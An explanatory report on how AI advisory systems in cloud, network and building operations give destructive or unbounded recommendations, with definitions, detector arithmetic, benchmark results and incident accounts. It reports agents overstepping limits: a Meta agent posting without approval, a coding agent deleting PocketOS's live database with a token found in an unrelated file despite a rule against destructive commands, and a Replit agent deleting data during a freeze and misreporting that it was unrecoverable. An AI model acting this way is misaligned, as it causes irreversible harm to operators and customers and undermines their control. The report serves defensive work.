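# Destructive and unbounded recommendations from AI advisers in infrastructure operations: how to define, detect and block them

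## What is an AI advisory system, and how can its words cause damage?

An AI advisory system recommends actions to the people who operate infrastructure but cannot carry them out itself. Most current systems use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Engineers consult these systems about cloud services, computer networks, industrial plants and buildings, often while something is broken. The system reads measurements and documents, suggests a likely cause and recommends a next step. Its output is a non-executable recommendation, meaning text that has an effect only if a person or another system acts on it.

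The research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps in 2016 for the use of machine learning in running IT systems. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on language models in this field and note that earlier deep-learning tools for repairing faults mostly only sorted incidents or recommended a solution. Automated advice therefore predates the use of language models in IT operations. Language models can also write the commands and scripts, so their advice may now be ready to paste.

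In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer finds during an outage that a database server has stopped accepting writes because its disk is full, and asks an AI assistant why the disk is full. The server runs an old release of the PostgreSQL database. The assistant answers that the directory pg_xlog takes up most of the disk and suggests deleting its contents, which it wrongly describes as old logs. The directory actually holds the write-ahead log, where the database records each change before applying it to the main data files, and which it uses to recover after a crash. Deleting this log can leave the database unable to start and can destroy transactions that customers believe are complete.

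People have made this mistake without AI. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes*, some users thought the pg_xlog directory held only inessential log files and deleted files from it by hand, "causing irrecoverable data loss". The developers renamed it pg_wal in version 10 to discourage the error. A blog post on depesz.com, *waiting for postgresql 10 rename pg xlog directory to pg wal* (2016), links such deletions to attempts to fix a full disk. Michael Paquier, who developed the change, was also thinking of users tempted to delete everything in the data folder whose name ends in "log". An AI assistant that works from directory names and sizes has the same misleading clue.

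### The path from text to damage

The path begins with the model's inputs. In the disk case, the telemetry (the server's measurements of itself) is a list of directory sizes, which shows that pg_xlog is large but not what it is for. The documents might include a runbook, a written procedure for operators, with the line "clear old logs when the disk fills". Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, sort such inputs by how far an operator can trust them. They class policies and approved configurations as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat logs and outside documents as untrusted. They give telemetry a mixed grade because it can be incomplete or misleading. Runbooks go out of date as systems change, and they warn that stale instructions can be worse than none. Free text can also carry a prompt injection, an instruction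 that an attacker plants in a ticket or log for the model to follow.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to reduce the staleness problem in an assistant planned for the control room of a particle detector at CERN. Experts would give each procedure a period of validity and retire it, or mark it obsolete, once a newer one replaced it. Operators would see the version and date of every passage used in an answer.

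Next, the model diagnoses the problem. A write-ahead log that keeps growing often means that the database cannot discard old files because a backup job is failing or a replica has fallen behind. The model may instead conclude that nobody has cleaned up the logs, which is simpler and consistent with the same directory listing. Bilal and colleagues call this failure narrative drift, meaning a coherent explanation only loosely tied to the system under investigation. They cite OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures from three enterprise systems with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry, on which the best agent fully solved only a small fraction of cases. OpenRCA tested AI agents' diagnoses rather than advice to people, and it used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

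A model that identifies faults accurately can still explain them wrongly. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). In one of them, fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at naming faults from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a standard benchmark, but the model could still give the wrong causal reasoning for a correct label. Neubauer and colleagues also warn of explanations that are coherent, persuasive and wrong, which a reader without expertise in the equipment will struggle to catch. Engineers who ask an assistant for help often lack that expertise.

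A recommendation can be bad even when the diagnosis is right, which is why *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing advice in industrial plants, calls for judging the proposed action separately. In the disk case, the adviser is right that pg_xlog has filled the disk but wrong to recommend deleting it. A destructive recommendation is one that, if followed as written, would cause a loss that nobody can undo in acceptable time. An unbounded recommendation omits a limit that the action needs, such as which files to delete or when to stop. Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and Xu, in work reviewed by Neubauer and colleagues, found that recommendations from a multi-agent system for optimising buildings varied from run to run, so one engineer may get a safe answer where a colleague gets a harmful one.

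Designers can limit what an adviser can recommend. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes a design for self-managing networks in which the advisory component can recommend only an increase, a decrease or no change. The component must justify its choice with measured values, and it cannot set the size of the change. A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, can recommend anything it can put into words.

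A person reads the advice and decides whether to act on it. During an outage, that person is short of time and may be tired, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes them more likely to follow the advice. Bilal and colleagues list what a reviewer should have before approving a change: the exact change, its preconditions, the results of completed checks, a plan for trying it on a small part of the system first, the conditions for reversing it, and links to the evidence. They wrote the list for software that executes changes, but an engineer using a chat window typically has only a paragraph and a command to review.

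Copying a command can introduce errors that the model did not make. A stray space in a file path can turn one target into two. The engineer may leave a placeholder unfilled, or type the command into a window connected to the wrong server. Sometimes the text goes into a ticket or a script, and another program runs it later with no one watching.

Last, the system changes, though by then it may no longer be in the state that the telemetry described. If a colleague has since repaired the backup job, the database is already clearing the directory and the deletion serves no purpose. In a network, devices apply an update at different moments, and Bilal and colleagues point out that the network can pass through unsafe states on the way to a correct final configuration, with traffic looping or getting lost. An operator can often reverse a network change, but can restore the deleted log only if someone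 kept a copy.

### Authority levels, and what "it only advises" means

An authority level describes what a system may do. At the lowest level, the system only gives advice, by reading data and returning text. At the next level, it drafts a specific change, which goes ahead only after a person approves it. At the third level, it runs certain operations within fixed limits without asking for approval each time, such as restarting one type of service at most twice an hour.

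Bilal and colleagues use four levels, and Neubauer and colleagues define four responsibility levels for buildings. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Authority level | Rungs in Bilal and colleagues | Responsibility levels in Neubauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Read-only copilot, which finds and summarises evidence; analyst, which runs queries and diagnoses | The model recommends; a human operator decides and acts |
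| Propose actions for approval | Planner-executor, where a person must approve the change | The model produces code, a report or a set of parameters; a human reviews it before execution |
| Act within fixed limits | Planner-executor, where it may use approved tools by itself; closed-loop controller | The model issues commands without prior approval, either in low-stakes matters such as comfort settings or in high-risk ones such as emergency ventilation |

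Bilal and colleagues come close to treating the table as a scale of danger. They write that the main damage at the low rungs is wasted time, unsupported advice and misleading explanations, while unsafe changes belong to the high rungs. They describe the underlying rule as qualitative, not as a measurement.

The disk case shows where the rule falls short. Bilal and colleagues divide a system's tools into three sets, T = T_read ∪ T_propose ∪ T_execute, and a system is advise-only if T_execute is empty. The engineer using it can still execute commands. A database administrator can delete any file on the server, and a command that the administrator pastes runs with the administrator's permissions. "It only advises" therefore describes the software's permissions, while the worst possible outcome depends on the permissions of whoever follows the advice.

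A second gap is that a command that an engineer copies and pastes bypasses the gate in Bilal and colleagues' scheme. Every action in T_execute must pass this gate, which automatically checks that the action complies with policy, has enough evidence behind it and keeps the system within its safety conditions. A pasted command never enters T_execute, so unless the organisation has some other control on the server, the engineer is the only check.

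The rule is partly right, because a person has to carry out the advice and will reject some bad suggestions. A read-only assistant also cannot repeat a mistake across a thousand servers while no one is watching. Advice should therefore cause harm less often than unsupervised action. How much less often depends on how well people check the advice, and any single mistake is just as severe.

A higher authority level can be safer than a lower one if it permits only narrow actions. Mermer and colleagues propose starting their CERN assistant in read-only mode and later adding "Quick Commands", buttons for procedures that experts have approved in advance with fixed ranges for every parameter. One such button would reset a specific subset of electronics boards under known safe conditions. The assistant would propose a command, explain it and show its low-level operations. An operator with the right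 role would have to confirm it, and a separate service would then check the command against the present state of the detector and block it if, say, the particle beam were in an unexpected condition. A button cannot delete a directory unless its procedure includes that step, whereas free-text advice can recommend the deletion. Mermer and colleagues report no results from operating this design.

### Where operators use such advisers

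Cloud and network operations have the clearest record. In a search up to 28 August 2026, Bilal and colleagues found 13 language-model systems that had been evaluated on real operational tasks. One is a read-only copilot, seven are analysts and five can propose or make limited changes. None is a closed-loop controller. Seven of the 13 have evidence from production or from an operational case, but six of those seven do not propose or make changes. One of the six, Xpert, recommends database queries to engineers investigating an incident. Of the five that can propose or make changes, four have run only in test environments, and nobody has evaluated any of the five through the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal.

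So most of the systems in real use are advisers, and most of those that make changes are prototypes. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the count misses tools that companies run internally and describe only in engineering posts or product documents, or not at all.

Security operations teams choose among similar actions, such as cutting an infected machine off from the network or blocking an address, and choosing the wrong target can stop a service just as an attack can. Bilal and colleagues include this work in their survey but count it together with research on attacks against AI agents, so their figures don't show deployment in security operations separately. In process plants, advice must also fit with safety systems, follow alarm rules and stay within the authority of each role, and a wrong suggestion can damage equipment as well as data.

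Buildings are further behind, at least in published research. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and judged none ready for adoption, three near-term and 63 fit only for research. Four studies reached a pilot in a real building, two of them in the same office, and none reported sustained operation. Four studies let a model issue low-risk commands without prior approval, but none allowed this for high-risk commands. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers up to March 2026, excluding preprints and vendor demonstrations, and one person assigned the categories. It cannot show what building managers have already bought or how many technicians consult general-purpose chatbots.

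### How to count a detector's errors

If an engineer is the only check on an assistant's recommendations, an obvious addition is a detector, a program that labels each recommendation acceptable, doubtful or forbidden. Most published tests of detectors use commands that AI agents issue, not advice that people read, but the arithmetic is the same. The counts below are invented and assume that an assistant gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are actually dangerous. The detector "flags" a recommendation when it labels it doubtful or forbidden.

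| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous items that the detector flags (18 of 20, or 90%). Some papers call it the detection rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector wrongly flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous (18 of 67, or about 27%). Nearly three in four of this detector's warnings would therefore be false, even though 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate both sound respectable. Recall also counts the two missed items equally, whether they would have destroyed a log file or the whole database.

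Precision also depends on what share of the recommendations are dangerous. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were dangerous, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag 180 dangerous items and 40 harmless ones, and its precision would rise to about 82%. A precision figure from a test therefore applies in a control room only if dangerous advice is about as common there as it was in the test.

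## What damage has followed from AI advice, and how often is the advice wrong?

In March 2026, Meta and Amazon each confirmed an incident in which an employee acted on an AI system's advice. Few such cases are public. Accidents in which an AI agent destroyed something by itself are better known, and they show what a bad action can do when nobody reviews it first. The best evidence of how often advice is wrong comes from tests that compare a model's answers with what engineers later established about real or simulated failures, because neither kind of incident reveals an error rate.

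### People who followed the advice

The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal communications and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, hoping for advice from colleagues, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see internal data about employees and users that they had no permission to see, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale.

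Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent did nothing except answer a question. The spokesperson said that a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply showed that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and faulted the engineer for not knowing better or making other checks.

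These accounts are compatible. The agent exceeded its authority by posting, but a person changed the access settings. The post could not itself change the systems that lost their protection, so for them it was a non-executable recommendation. The disclaimer did not stop the employee from following the advice, though one case cannot show whether such labels usually help. Other security problems also added to the severity, according to an employee cited by Privacy Guides.

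The Meta case also shows how hard it can be to say whether a loss is reversible. Meta closed the access within about two hours, but if someone had copied the data during that time, closing the access would not have brought it back.

In a statement about several recent outages of its shopping website and app, Amazon wrote that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is the stale-runbook problem that Bilal and colleagues warn about, occurring in a live service. Amazon does not say what the advice was, which outage followed or how long it lasted.

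The company still maintains that "the cause was unrelated to AI". It blames its own systems for letting a user error have a broader impact than it should have. That fairly describes why the damage spread, but it doesn't explain why the engineer made the error. Someone trying to prevent a repeat would want to fix the wiki and the tool's use of it, and add the missing limit on the change.

Amazon and the press disagree about how much more there was to the story. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, sets out both sides:

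- The Financial Times reported four high-severity incidents on the retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back to the third quarter, and the newspaper found that this reference had gone from a later version.
- CNBC obtained a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure. He wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and he planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.
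- Amazon answers that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code and that its cloud business, AWS, had no part in any of them. It describes the meeting about the outages as routine and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Nobody disputes the one case of bad advice, since Amazon itself disclosed it. Amazon did not link that case to the six-hour failure in its statement. Roytburg quotes Amazon as attributing the advice to "an agent", while the wording on Amazon's website is "an AI tool". In both versions, an engineer acted on the advice.

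Both companies attributed the incidents to human error. If other companies do the same, their records will mostly list accidents that follow from advice as operator mistakes, with no mention of the assistant. When an engineer pastes a suggested command, it is logged under the engineer's name, whereas an agent that deletes a database is logged under its own credentials. In both cases, reporters had seen internal documents. Two confirmed cases are therefore weak evidence of how common such accidents are.

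### Agents that acted without review

In the most fully documented accident of the other kind, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He wrote it about a day later, when he believed that three months of data might be gone for good. He had already contacted lawyers, and he blamed two suppliers. Press reports such as the one in Tom's Hardware draw on his post, so they do not independently confirm it.

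PocketOS used Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway.

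To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that grants access to Railway's programming interface (API). It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway did not warn him that it allowed every API operation, including deleting live storage. The agent then sent one request with the volumeDelete operation and the volume's identifier. The API did not require confirmation, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

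The volume held PocketOS's live data. It also held the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, and on the Saturday morning people came to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

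Railway later recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that the customer is "back up with all their data", which makes the more pessimistic parts of Crane's post out of date. The data seems to have come from off-site disaster backups that Railway keeps for itself. That detail is second-hand. Docrocket-mad, a customer asking Railway for the same help, gives it in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, citing a Railway post of 29 April. PocketOS could not have counted on those backups, because Crane did not know about them and Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion.

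Railway's account supports Crane on the central technical point. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions. A Railway employee had described the old behaviour as immediate and permanent deletion in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), in reply to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April.

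Crane puts great weight on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the action. The explanation is still useful because it quotes a rule from the model's instructions that forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. The rule's wording does not cover deleting a storage volume through a web API, although its purpose clearly does.

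If the same model had been able only to advise, it might have given an engineer the same one-line request. The engineer would have had to supply a token and could have asked why a credential problem called for deleting storage, and either step was a chance to stop. But the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which does not show whether it belongs to staging or the live service. An engineer who made the same assumption as the model and ran the request would have lost the same data and backups just as quickly.

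PocketOS is one of several reported cases. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he managed to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports another loss, which the engineer Alexey Grigorev suffered while using the programming tool Claude Code to update a website.

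### How often the advice is wrong

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, given a description of an outage, can name the cause and propose the fix. This task is close to operational advice, but no operator read or followed the written recommendations.

Tran and colleagues collected 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Google Workspace. The engineers who handled the incidents wrote the reports, which record 911 root causes and 832 mitigations (the actions that ended the incident). The researchers removed sentences that gave away the answer, had GPT-4.1 summarize the rest, and gave each report's title and summary to eight models.

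For most of the benchmark, software scored each answer by how closely its words or meaning resembled the engineers' own account. These scores are hard to interpret. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support cases. Engineers ended it by switching off the attachment feature and reversing a change to a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The model proposed identifying the root cause, implementing a fix, telling the users and holding a review afterwards. Although this advice would have helped nobody, it scored well because it shared many words with the engineers' account.

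So Tran and colleagues also checked a sample by hand. They drew 25 incidents from each of the five sources and graded three models' answers on all 125. (They report 700 predictions, but their counts add up to 750, half causes and half mitigations.) The models named the right cause in 26.4% of cases and the right mitigation in 25.9%. The grades for the mitigations were as follows.

| Grade | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | Total |
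|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Correct, but missing details | 41 | 22 | 19 | 82 |
| Correct in substance, with factual errors | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Incorrect: invented facts | 51 | 69 | 57 | 177 |
| Incorrect: faulty reasoning | 9 | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| No prediction, for lack of evidence | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Incorrect: other | 16 | 18 | 32 | 66 |
| Total | 125 | 125 | 125 | 375 |

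GPT-4.1 did best, with 49 correct mitigations out of 125, or 39%. Across the three models, only 8 of 375 answers matched the engineers' fix precisely. A short summary of an outage often does not contain enough information to determine the fix, but the models declined to answer for lack of evidence only 6 times in 375. An operator therefore could not have relied on them to decline when the evidence was insufficient.

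A good assistant in a control room may well do better than the models in the test, which were given no measurements, logs or runbooks and could not ask questions. The graders compared each answer with the one fix on record, so an alternative that would also have worked could count as wrong. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents to learn from, its mitigations moved closer to the engineers' wording, though the researchers did not repeat the check by hand. The hand-checked models are also well behind current ones. However, the reports were public, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make the results too flattering. The 26% figure comes from three older models given very little information, so it is not a reliable error rate for the assistants now in use.

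In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave the models much more information. Each model received the alerts that a fault had triggered and a map showing where the system's services ran and which depended on which. It worked either from all the data at once or step by step with simple tools. It then had to produce three ranked hypotheses, each naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path along which the fault had spread. Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 trials, but these cover only 300 distinct faults in two test applications, repeated with different models, ways of working and presentations of the data.

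The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of trials on the easier application and 9% on the harder one, which has more components and more types of fault. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%. The model's first hypothesis, which a hurried engineer might be most likely to act on, was right in at most 31% of trials on the easier application and at most 3.5% on the harder one. Letting the models investigate step by step did not reliably improve these figures, and it made the smallest models much worse.

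More data did not always make the models more accurate. Accuracy fell when Riddell and colleagues withheld measurements or logs, but it often rose when they withheld traces, the records of calls between services. The models tended to focus on these calls and miss other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

Riddell and colleagues then defined 16 types of reasoning failure and had another model, GPT-5, label 3,073 of the written reasoning records. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of those labels and largely agreed with them. The average record contained about five types of failure. Claims with too little support, including references to alerts that did not exist, were among the most common. Four types of failure were associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence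 arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after evidence had contradicted it.

An operator can catch some of these failures quickly, for example by checking whether a cited alert exists. It is harder to notice when the model blames the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it, because the symptom is real and the explanation fits it. An engineer who accepts that diagnosis may restart or rebuild a healthy server while the faulty one keeps running.

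The same caution about the models' age and size applies to these results. Riddell and colleagues used only models that a company can run on its own machines, because operational data is sensitive, and the largest of the six had 104 billion parameters. Their findings matter most to organisations that choose such models for that reason. They studied only diagnosis, so the models proposed no fixes.

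### Wrong advice and harmful advice

Both studies measure correctness but not harm, and neither measure can substitute for the other. The vague proposal about file attachments was wrong but harmless because it recommended no specific action. The advice to delete pg_xlog combined a correct observation with a destructive fix. *ADMITBench* evaluates actions separately for such cases.

The grades in *CloudIR-Bench* do not show how much damage wrong advice could do. An invented instruction to restart a healthy web server would interrupt service for a minute, but it would get the same grade, incorrect because of invented facts, as an invented instruction to drop a database table, which may destroy the company's customer records.

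Some of the answers counted as correct may also be unsafe to follow. Of the 97 correct mitigations, 82 lacked details. Tran and colleagues do not report which details, but in operations a missing detail can be the limit that keeps an action safe. In one of their incidents, Google engineers ended a delay in Gmail by reversing a specific configuration change. Suppose a model had answered "roll back the recent configuration changes". A grader might well accept this unbounded recommendation as correct but incomplete, yet an engineer who followed it as written could also undo an unrelated security fix made the same morning.

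Safety may therefore improve less than accuracy. Better models should be wrong less often, but they may also replace vague suggestions with exact commands, and wrong advice is much easier to carry out when it is exact.

Neither study gives a rate of destructive advice, and their results cannot be used to calculate one. If 74% of recommendations are wrong, the destructive share could still be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Without knowing that share, an operator cannot predict a detector's precision.

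Measuring how often AI advice is destructive would take a different kind of study. Researchers would need a large sample of recommendations that assistants gave to operators. For each one, engineers who know the system would have to judge what would happen if someone followed it as written, or carry it out on a disposable copy and compare the data, services and protections before and after. The sample would have to be much larger than those used to measure correctness. If one recommendation in 1,000 were destructive, a random sample of 375 would contain none about 69% of the time. If researchers checked 375 independent recommendations and found none destructive, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.8%. An organisation whose engineers receive 1,000 recommendations a day could still be getting up to eight destructive ones daily.

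## What makes a recommendation destructive or unbounded?

No standard definition of a destructive or an unbounded recommendation seems to exist. The closest thing to a shared term comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to software tools. Tool developers can attach a yes-or-no label called destructiveHint, which indicates whether a tool is destructive "as opposed to additive" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, because a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The contrast with "additive" also misses additions that remove a protection, such as a new firewall rule that admits every address.

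AI safety research has related terms, but they do not quite fit. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "destructive side effects" for cases in which an agent deletes files, overwrites data or sends unintended messages while pursuing a legitimate goal. This leaves out advice whose whole purpose is the deletion. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) covers written advice that is explicitly harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, or that goes beyond a feature's declared purpose, such as a treatment suggestion from a tool meant for configuration questions. A database assistant's recommendation to drop a live table fits neither description, because it is within the assistant's purpose and contains no forbidden content.

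The definitions below therefore combine parts of several schemes. Most of these schemes classify commands or the tool calls of AI agents. Applying them to advice requires grading the recommended action rather than the message, on the assumption that someone follows the words as written. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of agent action by how hard they are to undo, and it counts making a recommendation as fully reversible. The sender can withdraw the message, but that does not restore a table that an engineer has already dropped because of it.

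### Destructive: what the action would lose

The loss that makes a recommendation destructive may be of data, service, equipment or protection. Whether anyone can undo it in acceptable time depends first on what counts as undoing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring a change that an AI agent has made:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
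- Whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An engineer who deletes pg_xlog without keeping a copy fails the first condition. PocketOS failed the second, because only its hosting company could recover the deleted database. The Meta exposure may have failed the third.

Where exact restoration is impossible, compensation may be good enough. PocketOS's founder was compensating when he rebuilt the lost bookings. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as compensable if it leaves a limited difference that the responsible person accepts. In one of their experiments, dropping a newly created table in SQLite, a small database program, left an empty internal table behind. Few people would mind that, but a few missing reservations in a booking system would matter more.

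Undoing an action can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on small synthetic files that a second person had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second person's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. Anyone who calls an action reversible should therefore say for how long, since a simple restore erases more work with each later change.

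The acceptable recovery time depends on the service. Many organisations set a recovery time objective, the longest interruption they will tolerate. If the objective is one hour and restoring a database takes six, deleting the database is destructive even if every row comes back. PocketOS got its data back, but too late for the customers who came to collect cars that Saturday.

Under this definition, an action can be destructive however small the loss. Deleting one expired log file is destructive if no copy exists, even though nobody will need the file. The definition separates whether a loss is permanent from whether it matters. But a rule that forbade every destructive recommendation would also forbid routine cleanup, so a detector also needs some measure of the loss's importance.

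Even a detailed scheme leaves room for disagreement. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from R0 for read-only to R4 for disclosures and anything unrecognised. When they translated the Model Context Protocol's hints into the same classes, 118 of the 481 comparable tools got a different class. Sufi then reviewed a sample, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft classes, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. He approved most of those ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the figures don't measure the draft's accuracy or independent agreement. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, so a team needs to settle both points before it labels recommendations.

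### Unbounded: what the recommendation leaves out

The limit that an unbounded recommendation omits may be any of these:

- Targets. "Restart the affected servers" leaves the engineer to decide which servers those are.
- Size or rate. "Move traffic to the second data centre" does not say how much traffic, or how fast.
- Duration. "Turn on debug logging" can fill a disk by the weekend.
- A stopping condition. "Run the import again if it fails" permits an endless loop.
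- A way back. "Change the routing weights" includes no step for saving the present ones.

Not every action needs all five. Reading one log file needs no way back, and restarting one named server ends by itself.

Requests themselves often lack limits. Bilal and colleagues observe that even experienced network operators, when they state what they want, leave out limits such as the acceptable extent of an outage, the maintenance window or the boundaries between parts that must not fail together. An assistant that answers the question as asked will probably leave them out too.

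For network configuration, Bilal and colleagues give a condition under which an AI agent must ask for clarification. Let x be the present state of the network and S the set of changes that pass all current checks. The request is too ambiguous if S contains two changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, such that for some source s and class of traffic c

Path(x ⊕ Δ₁, s, c) ≠ Path(x ⊕ Δ₂, s, c),

where ⊕ means "with this change applied". In words, two changes both look acceptable but send some traffic along different routes. A similar test works for written advice: could two competent engineers follow the words faithfully and produce different results? It finds missing targets well. It is weaker on duration, because both engineers might leave the debug logging on indefinitely.

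"Keep adding servers until latency falls" is unbounded because its stopping condition may never be met. If the database is the bottleneck, each new server opens more connections to it and latency gets worse. Bilal and colleagues similarly note that their control procedure for agents is certain to finish only if it keeps a count that never goes down and stops when that count reaches a finite limit. The server advice needs the same kind of limit, such as "or until you have added four".

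A recommendation can have either fault without the other.

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Delete one named, expired log file | Drop the old tables |
| Not destructive | Read one log file | Keep adding servers until latency falls (destroys nothing at first) |

The two faults also need different fixes. Naming the tables bounds the recommendation "drop the old tables", but following it still deletes the data. A backup makes the data recoverable, but the engineer still has to work out which tables are old.

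### Advice that removes a protection

Advice to switch off a protection needs its own class. Protections include alarms, firewalls, backup jobs and interlocks, which stop a machine in unsafe conditions such as an open guard door. An engineer can usually switch the protection back on in seconds, so a scale based only on reversibility will rate the action as mild. Any damage comes later and has a different immediate cause.

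Suppose an assistant recommends turning off the nightly backup because it slows a database down. The engineer does so, and the database gets faster. If a disk fails four months later, the newest backup will be four months old, and the incident report will probably list only the disk failure as the cause.

People don't notice the danger in this kind of advice because nothing breaks when they follow it. Often the original problem goes away. The alarm stops, or the blocked connection starts to work, and the engineer reasonably concludes that the advice was right. At Meta, the systems kept running throughout the exposure.

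Ordinary tests can miss an absent protection too. In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) describes preparing an allowlist, which specifies the network addresses that may connect, for his home laboratory. One program wrote the list as separate lines, but the next expected a structured format called JSON. The allowlist would have loaded, passed the basic tests and blocked nobody, but a review caught the fault before deployment. He concluded that a guarantee is a hypothesis until it has been triggered.

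Some published schemes partly account for this class. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* labels a change to branch protection, the rule that keeps unreviewed code out of the main version of a program, "risk-amplifying" instead of rating its reversibility. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions by reversibility, scope and privilege, meaning whether the action gives someone else lasting access or otherwise expands what they can do. Opening a firewall scores on privilege, but turning off a backup or a temperature alarm does not obviously do so, because nobody gains access.

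A broader check is to ask which safeguard will be missing if the advice is followed, for how long, and what will replace it in the meantime. Technicians bypass interlocks for maintenance and may have no other way to do the work. Acceptable advice would name the interlock, set an end time, put someone beside the stop button and require a test once the interlock is back on. Without an end time, the bypass can easily become permanent, because the machine still runs normally without the interlock.

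### The same examples under three schemes

Three existing schemes show how differently people draw these lines, although none of them was designed for advice.

To train a classifier, Notaro, Haeri and colleagues (2024) labelled commands that human operators had entered on Huawei's production systems as SAFE, RISKY or BLOCKED (*Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures*). SAFE commands only read from the system or do not change it significantly. RISKY commands may change it irreversibly and cause damage, so they require extra privileges. BLOCKED commands will irreversibly alter the system's correct state, and nobody may run them.

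GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, documentation for a beta feature, covers the tools that AI agents use on its software-development platform. Read tools retrieve information, write tools create or modify things, and delete tools remove them, possibly permanently. By default, agents can use read tools freely but need a user's approval to use write or delete tools.

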